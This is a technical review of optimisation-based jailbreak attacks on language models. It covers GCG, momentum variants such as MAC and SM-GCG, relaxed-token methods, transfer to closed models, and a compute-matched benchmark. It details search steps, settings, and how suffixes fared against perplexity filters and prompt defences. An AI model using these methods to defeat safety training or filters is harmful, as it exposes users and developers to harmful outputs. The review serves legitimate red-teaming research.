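GCG represents the token at each suffix position i as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings, so it is possible to compute a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector as if its entries could vary smoothly. The gradient g also has one entry per vocabulary token. By the chain rule, the entry for token b is its embedding multiplied by the gradient in the formula above, so the estimated effect of replacing a with b at position i is

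$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

One step of the search then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the request and the current suffix, and compute the token-forcing loss and its gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
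4. Run the model on each copy and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, with k = 256 and B = 512. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 single swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each step measures at most a tenth of them. A run of 500 steps still requires 256,000 loss measurements, which take up most of the computing time. Step 5 does not compare the best copy with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

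A toy example with a vocabulary of five tokens shows why GCG measures the loss instead of relying on the gradient alone. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number z, the suffix is one token long, and the loss is (z − 2)². The current token is "oak", at z = 0, where the loss is 4 and its slope is −4.

| Token | Embedding z | Gradient entry | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
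| oak (current) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| fog | 1 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| jug | 2.5 | −10 | −6 | 0.25 |
| red | 5 | −20 | −16 | 9 |
| sip | −1 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

If z could move by just 0.1, the gradient would predict a fall of 0.4 in the loss, and the actual fall would be 0.39. But a swap has to move z much further. The gradient ranks "red" first, with a predicted loss of −16, although this loss cannot fall below zero. HotFlip would choose "red" and raise the loss from 4 to 9. With k = 3, GCG would shortlist "red", "jug" and "fog", measure the loss for all three and keep "jug". The gradient still helps here because it rules out "sip" without running the model on it.

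In real searches, the gradient also contains information that GCG ignores. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient entry was positive. This fits the formula, in which a positive entry for the current token makes every replacement look better. GCG, however, picks positions at random. Li and colleagues restricted the search to positions with positive entries and replaced several tokens at a time. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 54% to 74%, and the search ran up to 1.5 times as fast.

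GCG considers token replacements at all positions, while AutoPrompt considers them at only one, and this made a large difference in some tests. With the same number of loss measurements per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B output 88% of the target strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. When a single suffix had to work on 100 new requests, both methods succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, but with Llama-2-7B-Chat GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%.

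### Many requests and several source models

To search for a suffix that works on many requests, GCG sums their gradients before making the shortlists and sums their losses before choosing the best copy. It limits the length of each gradient before summing so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix succeeds on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually worked better than using them all from the start. It also saves computation early on, since measuring 512 copies on 25 requests takes 12,800 runs of the model per step.

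The same sums can include gradients from several source models, but only if the models share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Gradients are added entry by entry, so each entry must refer to the same token in every model. If one tokeniser splits "unhelpful" into three tokens and another treats it as one, the suffixes may not have the same number of positions. Image attacks don't have this problem because every classifier can receive the same pixels.

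The restriction applies only to the source models, because the finished suffix is ordinary text that a target model can tokenise in its own way. But the restriction tends to limit the search to closely related source models, such as different sizes of Vicuna, and attacks trained on closely related models may capture less of what other models have in common. Researchers returned to multi-model training in 2025 and 2026.

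### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 other requests. The developers have since replaced the versions tested. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

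| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request followed by "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
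| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Plain requests had such low success rates that the higher rates in the table are strong evidence that some suffixes transferred. The bottom row is less useful for measuring how well a typical suffix transfers, because it allows up to four attempts per request. For PaLM-2, each attempt consisted of eight sampled replies, so a request could receive up to 32. The paper's text gives slightly higher rates than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

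When the Guanaco models were added, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. There is only one suffix from the larger group of models, so these results can't show how much of either change was due to the extra models rather than chance.

How success was judged is another source of uncertainty. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which could require a person to decide. Other researchers attribute a simpler rule to the same work, in which an attack fails if the reply contains a listed refusal phrase. The appendix to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 phrases, which include "I'm sorry" but also "Hello!" and "illegal", so a harmful answer that calls something illegal would count as a failure.

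Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was unusually exposed because Vicuna's training data included replies from ChatGPT. Image attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. As a test, they proposed building similar copies of other closed models. In one comparison, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models that had learned from Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of black-box models. That average covers several targets, so it doesn't show whether copying Claude helps against Claude itself. The low rates for Claude may partly reflect a filter that appeared to block some inputs in its chat interface.

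In a search on four source models, transfer improved during the first half as the loss fell, then declined during the second half as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as possible overfitting to the source models. Transfer similarly declined with more steps in image attacks without momentum.

By December 2024, the same attack was succeeding much less often. Li and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on 388 requests and reported success rates of 10% to 12% on GPT-3.5, 4% to 10% on GPT-4 and at most 3% on GPT-4o and Claude 3. They checked replies for refusal phrases, had a language model judge the rest and then reviewed the results by hand. This stricter checking and changes to the closed models could both have lowered the rates. But Li and colleagues' own version of the search reached 54% on GPT-3.5, so that model was still vulnerable to optimised suffixes.

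### The 2024 challenge

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on a wider range of open models. "Universal" in their title refers to transfer between models. They ran GCG three times on each of the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used or found promising: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. Each run used 25 requests from a set chosen to avoid near-duplicates and was limited to 24 hours.

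The researchers tested the suffixes on 13 models with the same 25 requests, so a suffix could transfer without working on new requests. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the replies. For each model, they subtracted the no-attack baseline from the success rate, counted any negative result as zero and averaged the gain over the three runs.

The suffixes from the Vicuna models transferred to Guanaco-7B, and those from two of the three source groups transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

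Meade and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the type of safety training. Llama-2, Gemma and Starling had been trained on preferences between answers (preference optimisation), while the other models had learned only by imitating example answers. Suffixes optimised directly on the preference-trained models did not transfer consistently either. Those from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Some barely worked on the model they were optimised on, and the average gain on Llama-2-13B-Chat was only 4 percentage points.

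To examine the effect of imitation more closely, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on three sets of example answers, one of which included replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the preference-trained version of the same model. Without a suffix, the model trained on that set gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average across five safety tests, compared with 0.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But it gained little of Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to suffixes. GCG found effective suffixes for the new model within the first few steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was slow and difficult to attack.

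Suffixes optimised on models trained by imitation also worked on new requests. On four of these models, the gain was larger on 25 unseen requests from the same collection than on the 25 used to optimise the suffixes.

### Reading the two sets of results together

Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, and they reproduced some of them, including transfer to GPT-3.5 when success was judged by checking for refusal phrases. They found little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG transfers reliably, which for them would mean that most runs produce a good suffix and that the suffix works on most other models. Zou and colleagues had shown that a few suffixes could transfer to several closed models, which remains true even if most runs fail.

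Differences in reporting widen the apparent gap between the studies. Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes, or counted a request as successful if any of four worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three runs. When Meade and colleagues repeated the direct attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of three suffixes succeeded on 59.7% of new requests, compared with 84% in the original paper. The average across the three was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points.

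The evidence for the role of safety training is weaker. The best of it comes from the experiment with the fine-tuned Llama-2 models, which all started from the same base model. But Llama-2-7B-Chat differed from the others in the amount and content of its training as well as in its use of preference optimisation. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted transferred suffixes without preference optimisation, while GPT-3.5 was vulnerable even with it. Vicuna's use of ChatGPT replies might explain why suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, but not why they transferred to PaLM-2. Later research has looked for explanations inside the models.

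Results on closed models can't settle how well the attack transfers, because a suffix that fails on one in 2024 may never have transferred, or the developer may have blocked it. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues cited undisclosed fixes and unknown filters as reasons to concentrate on open models.

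Open models allow a fairer comparison, but results still vary between runs. If the success rates of suffixes from the same method can differ by 20 percentage points or more on the model they were optimised on, a single run of GCG is a poor baseline for judging momentum or any other change to the search.

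## Momentum in the token search, 2024–2026

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) introduced Momentum Accelerated GCG (MAC), which keeps the old gradients in a running average, an idea taken from the image attack MI-FGSM. Zhang and Wei mainly wanted to make the search faster, because a standard GCG run of 500 steps takes tens of minutes for a single request. They also argued that the best token swaps vary between steps and between requests, so a steadier gradient should make the search more reliable.

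### How MAC changes the search

At step t, MAC computes the gradient g_t of the token-forcing loss, exactly as GCG does, and mixes it into a running average g:

$$g \leftarrow \mu\, g + (1-\mu)\, g_t$$

MAC then builds the shortlist for each suffix position from the averaged gradient g instead of the latest gradient g_t. With μ = 0.6, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.4 in the average, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. The last five gradients account for 92% of the total weight. With μ = 0, MAC is the same as GCG.

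The rest of the step is the same as in GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that GCG uses the gradient only to help choose candidate swaps, then selects among them by measured loss. Momentum therefore changes only which swaps the search proposes. If a token has a good average score but raises the loss in the current suffix, the search will reject it in favour of any candidate with a lower measured loss.

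In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient sets the direction in which every pixel value moves, and the attack doesn't check whether the step helped. Momentum has less influence in MAC, but it adds very little overhead. MAC stores one extra array of numbers and still spends nearly all its computing time measuring losses.

MI-FGSM sums gradients and MAC averages them, but this hardly matters. Apart from the starting value, the average is the sum multiplied by 1 − μ, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The more important difference is that MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its total size before adding it. MAC doesn't, so one unusually large gradient can dominate its shortlists for several steps.

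Old gradients may also be less useful in text. An image changes only slightly between steps, so the previous gradient comes from almost the same point. Replacing a token is a larger, abrupt change that can alter the effect of every other token in the suffix. In *SM-GCG*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that even small movements in embedding space gave gradients that were a poor guide to useful swaps. Averaging such gradients could help by cancelling noise or hurt by mixing in outdated information.

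Momentum also doesn't fix one weakness in how GCG ranks tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that a token's gradient score depends on both how far the swap moves the embedding and whether it moves it in a helpful direction, so a distant token can rank highly even if its direction is poor. In the earlier toy example, "red" ranked first because it was the furthest from the current token. MAC averages the gradient but ranks tokens by the same rule. TAO-Attack changes the rule to give priority to direction.

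### A worked example

Suppose two tokens, "fern" and "moss", compete for one place on a shortlist. Each token's score is its negated gradient entry, so a higher score is better. Fern scores 1 at every step, while moss alternates between 3 and −3. The table shows what happens when μ = 0.6 and the running average starts at the first gradient, as in MAC.

| Step | Fern, current and average | Moss, current | Moss, average | GCG picks | MAC picks |
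|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | moss | moss |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.60 | fern | fern |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.56 | moss | moss |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −0.26 | fern | fern |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.04 | moss | moss |
| 6 | 1 | −3 | −0.58 | fern | fern |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | moss | fern |

The average for moss eventually alternates between 0.75 and −0.75. If its peak is A, the previous value was −A, so A = 0.6 × (−A) + 0.4 × 3, which gives A = 0.75. Fern's average stays at 1, so MAC picks fern at every step from the sixth onwards, while GCG keeps switching.

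Whether this helps depends on why moss alternates. If the search is switching between two requests, and moss helps with one and hurts with the other, fern is the better choice for a suffix that has to work on both. But if moss's score changes because other tokens in the suffix have changed, the current score is the relevant one, and at step 7 MAC leaves out the more promising token. In a real search the shortlist holds hundreds of tokens, so averaging matters only for those near the cut-off.

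### One request or many

When MAC optimises a suffix for a single request, the running average combines gradients from successive versions of that suffix. When it optimises one suffix for many requests, it computes the gradient for one request, adds it to the average, swaps a token and moves on to the next request. The average carries over, so it combines gradients from different requests as well as different versions of the suffix.

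In Zhang and Wei's tests, the version without momentum (μ = 0) uses one request at a time, whereas the original GCG sums the gradients of all the requests in use before each swap. Using one request takes less compute per swap but gives a noisier gradient. Momentum restores some of the missing averaging, so a gain over this version doesn't show that momentum would improve the original GCG. Zhang and Wei acknowledge that they used only one request per update and suggest larger batches for future work.

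### MAC's results on the source model

Zhang and Wei tested MAC on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with 100 requests from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They used shortlists of 256 tokens, measured 256 copies at each update and stopped after 20 epochs. They counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. They recognise that this rule produces both false positives and false negatives, but consider it fair for comparing methods.

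For the single-request attack, the table gives the average success rate in per cent and its standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds, along with the average number of steps to success.

| μ | Vicuna, ASR | Vicuna, steps | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GCG) | 75.0 ± 1.2 | 12.62 | 83.8 ± 1.4 | 5.88 |
| 0.2 | 76.6 ± 2.1 | 12.37 | 85.6 ± 3.1 | 6.27 |
| 0.4 | 76.2 ± 4.8 | 12.46 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 6.27 |
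| 0.6 | 76.0 ± 2.1 | 12.55 | 87.2 ± 1.9 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 72.4 ± 3.6 | 13.05 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 6.09 |

On Vicuna, the best setting raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so chance could easily explain it. The gain of 3.4 points on Mistral at μ = 0.6 is clearer, although it is the largest among the four settings tested. The results show little of the acceleration in the method's name. The largest saving on Vicuna was a quarter of a step, and on Mistral three of the four settings needed more steps than GCG.

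The differences were larger in the many-request attack. Zhang and Wei divided the 100 requests into five groups of 20, optimised a suffix on each group and tested it on all 100, including the 20 used to optimise it. With 20 requests in each epoch, a run makes 400 updates, although they describe it in the paper's introduction as only 20 steps. The "best" columns give the highest success rate that any suffix reached during a run, averaged over the five runs.

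| μ | Vicuna, average | Vicuna, best | Mistral, average | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1 ± 8.7 | 72.7 ± 15.4 | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 80.3 ± 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 35.9 ± 6.0 | 74.9 ± 15.3 | 60.0 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 ± 7.3 | 81.9 ± 12.5 | 61.7 ± 2.5 | 82.0 ± 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 48.6 ± 15.0 | 86.1 ± 9.0 | 61.9 ± 1.8 | 82.5 ± 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 43.4 ± 13.7 | 83.8 ± 9.2 | 60.5 ± 3.0 | 85.5 ± 7.7 |

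The paper's headline result is a rise in the average success rate on Vicuna from 38.1% to 48.6%. But the spread between runs also grew, from 8.7 to 15.0 points, and with five runs per setting the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points. Zhang and Wei say momentum makes the attack more stable. This is true of the best suffixes on Vicuna, whose spread fell from 15.4 to 9.0 points, but not of the average success rate.

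The best rates also overestimate how well a suffix would work on new requests, because Zhang and Wei chose each suffix by its score on the test requests. They did this for both MAC and GCG, so the comparison between them is still informative.

Momentum seems to help more with many requests than with one, at least on Vicuna. This fits the worked example, where averaging is most useful when different requests favour different tokens. On Mistral, though, the average gain was about 3 points in both settings.

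### How much the transfer result supports

To test transfer, Zhang and Wei took the suffixes with the highest success rates from the many-request attacks. They tried the suffixes from Mistral on Vicuna, and vice versa.

| Input | Vicuna as target | Mistral as target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| GCG suffix | 11.3% | 46.0% |
| MAC suffix, μ = 0.6 | 12.3% | 51.3% |

With momentum, the attack succeeded on about one more request out of 100 on Vicuna and five more on Mistral. The paper gives no spread for these figures, but on the source model, success rates varied by several points between runs even when averaged over 100 requests, so differences of this size could come from the choice of suffixes.

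Mistral's baseline is also a problem, because the judge counted 42.5% of its replies to plain requests, with no suffix, as successes. Most of MAC's 51.3% therefore doesn't depend on the suffix. GCG added 3.5 points to the baseline and MAC added 8.8. Some of these extra successes could be replies that merely avoided the listed refusal phrases, because an unusual suffix can confuse a model without making it comply.

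Even if the gains are real, they may not reflect better transfer. MAC's best suffixes were also stronger on Vicuna, their source model, succeeding on 86.1% of requests against 72.7% for GCG's. The ratio of the success rate on Mistral to that on Vicuna was slightly lower for MAC (51.3/86.1 = 0.60) than for GCG (46.0/72.7 = 0.63). Subtracting the no-attack baselines from all four rates reverses the order, giving 0.11 for MAC and 0.05 for GCG.

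In the 2017 image experiments with Inception-v3 as the source model, attacks with and without momentum both fooled the source on every image, so momentum's improvement on other models could not come from a higher success rate on the source. A comparable test for suffixes would run GCG until its success rate on the source model matched MAC's, then compare their transfer. It would also need many more runs and more than two models.

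### MAC under defences

Zhang and Wei also tested the many-request attack on Vicuna with three defences. A perplexity filter rejects input to which a language model assigns too low a probability, as it often does with gibberish suffixes. Self-reminder adds an instruction to respond responsibly. In-context defence (ICD) places an example of a refused harmful request before the user's request.

| Defence on Vicuna | GCG | MAC |
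|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Self-reminder | 65.8% | 75.0% |
| ICD, one example | 35.8% | 62.5% |

MAC did better in every row, and the gap under the perplexity filter is the largest in the paper. Zhang and Wei infer that momentum produces suffixes with lower perplexity and call this an unexpected benefit. But they don't report the suffixes' perplexity, and neither the token-forcing loss nor the momentum update rewards natural text.

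The filter result could also depend on very few suffixes. Each suffix is added to every request, so the filter will probably block most of those requests if the suffix looks improbable enough. With only five suffixes, one from each run, the success rate could change by tens of percentage points if the filter let through two or three more of them.

It is also unclear which value of μ these tests used. Zhang and Wei report μ = 0.5, but the rates without a defence are identical to the best rates for μ = 0 and μ = 0.6 in the earlier experiment. They may have copied the no-defence rates from the earlier table or misstated μ. Either way, the comparison needs repeating before it can support a claim that momentum helps suffixes get past filters.

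### Spatial momentum

MAC averages gradients over time. Gu and colleagues' method, SM-GCG, also averages them over altered versions of the current input, following image attacks that average over altered copies of an image. If T_i is one such alteration and x is the request with its suffix, the gradient becomes

$$g = \alpha \nabla L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{32} \lambda_i \nabla L(T_i(x))$$

The weight α on the unaltered input is 0.25, and the λ_i are the weights on the 32 alterations. Six of the gradients come from the lowest-loss copies in the previous step, six from replacing a word with a synonym, and six from shifting the tokens by one place or replacing one at random. The other 14 come from adding a little random noise to the one-hot vectors or the embeddings. SM-GCG then applies MAC's running average over time, with μ = 0.4. It still makes the final choice between copies by their exact loss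 on the unaltered request.

The reasoning is that a good suffix should survive small changes to the request. If replacing "convincing" with "credible" makes a suffix fail, the search has probably exploited the specific wording. Averaging over such changes should favour tokens that work for all of them. This argument concerns robustness to rewording on one model, and it applies to transfer only if suffixes that survive rewording also depend less on the quirks of that model.

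Gu and colleagues tested SM-GCG on Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 requests and up to 500 steps. They report a success rate 10–15% higher than the baselines on Llama-2, the most resistant of the three. On Vicuna, SM-GCG did worse than plain GCG. They suggest that a single gradient is good enough on Vicuna and that the extra samples slow the search, but they don't test this explanation.

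In a smaller experiment on Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 8 of 20 requests and the full method on 14. If the methods were equally good and the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Each of the five kinds of alteration also improved on GCG when used alone. Gu and colleagues also used 20 requests to choose among nine combinations of the number of samples and μ.

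The SM-GCG paper also offers the loss curve as support. The average loss fluctuated less and ended lower with SM-GCG, which the paper interprets as a sign that the search had reached a flat region, where small changes to the suffix raise the loss only slightly. But the curve shows only how the loss changed over time. Showing that the region is flat would require measuring the loss of many suffixes close to the final one.

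They also report a rank correlation of −0.995 between loss and success rate, averaged over ten runs, and conclude that the loss is a reliable guide to success. But a correlation close to −1 is unsurprising, because within a single run the loss falls and the success rate rises as the search proceeds. The correlation doesn't show that a method with a lower final loss will succeed more often than one with a higher final loss, and Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled replies show that many low-loss attacks fail.

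Gu and colleagues report that SM-GCG transfers better than GCG but still overfits to the source model. They attribute this to differences in architecture and safety training, and to the search still following one model's gradients. They propose optimising on several models at once, as Dong and colleagues did with image classifiers.

### Momentum with relaxed tokens

Zhang and Wei left other optimisers, such as Adam, for later work, and others have since tried Nesterov momentum across several source models. Another group of attacks searches over mixtures of tokens instead of swapping whole ones. Each suffix position holds a mixture, such as 60% "fern" and 40% "moss", and the model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings. The percentages can change gradually, so the search can use ordinary gradient descent. The attack must turn the mixtures back into real tokens, either at the end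 or at regular intervals.

Momentum suits optimisation over token mixtures better than it suits GCG's token swaps. Successive mixtures differ only slightly, so recent gradients are less likely to be out of date. The averaged gradient also changes the mixture directly, instead of proposing swaps that must be tested separately. The difficulty is converting the mixture to tokens, because the tokens with the largest shares can have a high loss even when the mixture has a low one.

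*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) introduced ADC, which starts with dense mixtures of many tokens and makes them sparser as the search proceeds. By the end, almost all the weight at each position should rest on one token, so converting the mixtures to discrete tokens should change little. ADC differs from GCG in its number of steps, its search width and the way it represents tokens, so comparing their success rates can't isolate the effect of momentum or any other part of the optimiser.

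Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used exponentiated gradient descent (EGD). If x holds the shares of the tokens at one position and F is the loss, the basic update is

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n \odot \exp\left(-\eta \nabla F(x_n)\right)}{z_n}$$

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, η is the learning rate and z_n is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new shares add up to 1. Suppose fern and moss each have a share of 0.5, their gradient entries are 2 and −2, and η is 0.1. The update multiplies fern's share by 0.82 and moss's by 1.22. Dividing the results by their sum gives shares of 0.40 and 0.60. Because the multipliers are always positive, no share can become negative.

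In their experiments, Biswas and colleagues replaced the plain gradient with the version used by Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\nabla F, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)(\nabla F)^2$$

The first formula is the same as MAC's, with β₁ = 0.9 in place of μ, so the latest gradient has a weight of only 0.1. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up in the early steps. The update then divides m by the square root of v, which reduces the step for entries whose gradients have recently been large. AdaMI scales its momentum in a similar way for images. After each step, the attack takes the most probable token at every position, measures the loss of that real suffix and keeps the best one so far.

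Across 50 requests from each of four collections, EGD had a higher overall success rate than GCG on all five open models tested. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, EGD succeeded on 20.5% of requests and GCG on 13.5%, and on Mistral-7B the rates were 60.0% and 49.5%. But Biswas and colleagues didn't run EGD without Adam. Their closest baseline, a version of PGD for text, also works on mixtures of tokens and uses Adam with β₁ = 0.9, so EGD's advantage over PGD must come from something other than the presence of momentum. The paper's proof that EGD converges doesn't cover the version with Adam.

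The transfer results lack a no-attack baseline and a comparison with other attacks. Suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on 47.0% of requests to Mistral, and those from Vicuna on 49.0%. These similar rates might mean that the suffixes transfer well, or that Mistral answers many of these requests anyway. Zhang and Wei measured a rate of 42.5% on Mistral without an attack, which makes the second explanation plausible, though they used a looser judge and the model version may differ. Suffixes from both sources also succeeded on about 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, but Biswas and colleagues had limited success with GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

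### A comparison with equal computation

These papers use different models, judges and numbers of steps, so their results don't show which search is best. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attack algorithms, compares 33 published methods under more controlled conditions. Each method has to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens, with no request in the prompt. Because the targets are random, a method can't exploit phrases such as "Sure, here is" that are already fairly likely. The study also removes components designed for jailbreaks, such as penalties on refusals.

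Each method can use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The study estimates that a gradient takes three times as much computation as a loss measurement, since it requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. For a model with seven billion parameters, this limit allows roughly 550 steps of GCG with 512 copies each, compared with 20 steps in Zhang and Wei's single-request experiment. The table gives the mean token-forcing loss on targets that the study did not use for tuning, so lower is better.

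| Attack | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| SM-GCG | 6.65 | 4.14 | 12.62 | 2.30 | 2.83 | 5.71 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| MAC, tuned | 4.36 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.36 | 2.74 |
| SM-GCG, tuned | 5.40 | 4.09 | 7.31 | 1.82 | 2.60 | 4.24 |

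The best evidence that momentum helps the token search is that MAC had a lower loss than GCG on four of the five models. Researchers who didn't invent MAC ran the comparison and gave both methods the same amount of computation. Still, the differences are modest compared with the variation in each model's results, where MAC's standard deviations range from 1.0 to 2.9. A loss of 3.85 corresponds to a probability of no more than about 2%, so neither method usually came close to forcing the target.

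For the tuned rows, an automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings for each method on Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss by 1.17, about twice as much as adding momentum did, and tuned GCG beat MAC with its default settings. Comparing a tuned new method with default GCG could therefore make the effect of tuning look like an improvement in the algorithm. Momentum still helped on average when both methods were tuned. MAC's mean loss was 0.58 lower than GCG's before tuning and 0.52 lower after, although tuned MAC did worse than tuned GCG on Llama-2.

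SM-GCG's poor mean comes largely from Gemma-7B. On the other four models, its average loss with default settings was 3.98, better than GCG's 4.28 but worse than the 3.68 of MAC, the simpler method it builds on. After tuning, it trails GCG on those four models as well, with a loss of 3.48 against 3.19. Its extra gradients use up part of the budget, and the benchmark has no request for its synonym replacement to reword, so it may do relatively better on real jailbreaks.

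ADC's mean loss over the five models was 4.47, almost the same as GCG's, but it varied far more between models, from 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B to 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning ADC's settings on Qwen lowered its loss on that model to 5.24 but raised the five-model mean to 6.03. Settings that suit one model can evidently worsen results on others, even when the attack optimises a new suffix for each.

Momentum may also add less to a search that already has a better gradient. One of the strongest published methods in the benchmark, which rescales gradients inside the model, had an average loss of 3.23 without momentum. An early algorithm designed by one of the agents combined the same kind of rescaling with momentum and had an average loss of 3.55. Its loss was higher on all five models, although other settings may have differed too.

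The benchmark measures only optimisation. Each method has white-box access to every model and builds a new suffix for each one, so MAC's lower losses don't show whether its suffixes would work on a model not used in the search.

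## Starting points and modified gradients taken from image attacks, 2024–2026

Momentum changes which swaps a suffix search proposes, but the search still starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's ordinary gradient. In image attacks, BETAK learns a better starting perturbation, and other methods alter the gradient inside the source model before the attack uses it. Since 2024, several groups have tried similar changes in suffix searches.

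### Why the starting suffix matters

GCG typically starts from a row of identical punctuation marks. Each step keeps the best of the swaps it tests, regardless of which swaps will be possible next, so the result can depend on the starting string.

The table shows invented losses for a two-token suffix and a vocabulary of three tokens. Rows give the first token and columns the second.

| | fern | moss | reed |
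|---|---|---|---|
| **fern** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **moss** | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| **reed** | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the search measures every possible swap at each step, a starting suffix with a lower loss can lead to a worse result. From "moss moss", with a loss of 5, the search moves to "moss reed" at 1.5 and then to "reed reed" at 0.5, the lowest loss in the table. From "fern moss", with a loss of 3, it moves to "fern fern" at 2, where every swap raises the loss. GCG doesn't compare the new suffix with the old one, so the search returns to "fern moss" and keeps alternating between the two.

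A real search samples swaps at random from a much larger set, so it is less likely to get stuck in such a loop, but it can still spend many steps in a poor region. Jia, Pang and colleagues attacked one request from four starting points, each made of a different repeated symbol, and the loss fell at different speeds (*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, 2024). Because they tested only one request, some of the difference could come from the random choice of swaps.

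### Easy-to-hard initialisation

Jia and colleagues also found that some requests are much easier to attack than others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG progressed quickly on requests about fraud but slowly on some other categories. Their easy-to-hard initialisation first finds a suffix for one randomly chosen fraud request, then uses it as the starting point for the other requests. This relies on universality, meaning that a suffix that works on one request often lowers the loss on others.

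I-GCG combines this start with two other changes. The first, "harmful guidance", adds a statement to the target string that the reply is harmful, to prevent replies that agree to help and then refuse. The second replaces several tokens per step. The search ranks the seven best single swaps, applies the first, then the first two together, and so on, and keeps the combination with the lowest measured loss.

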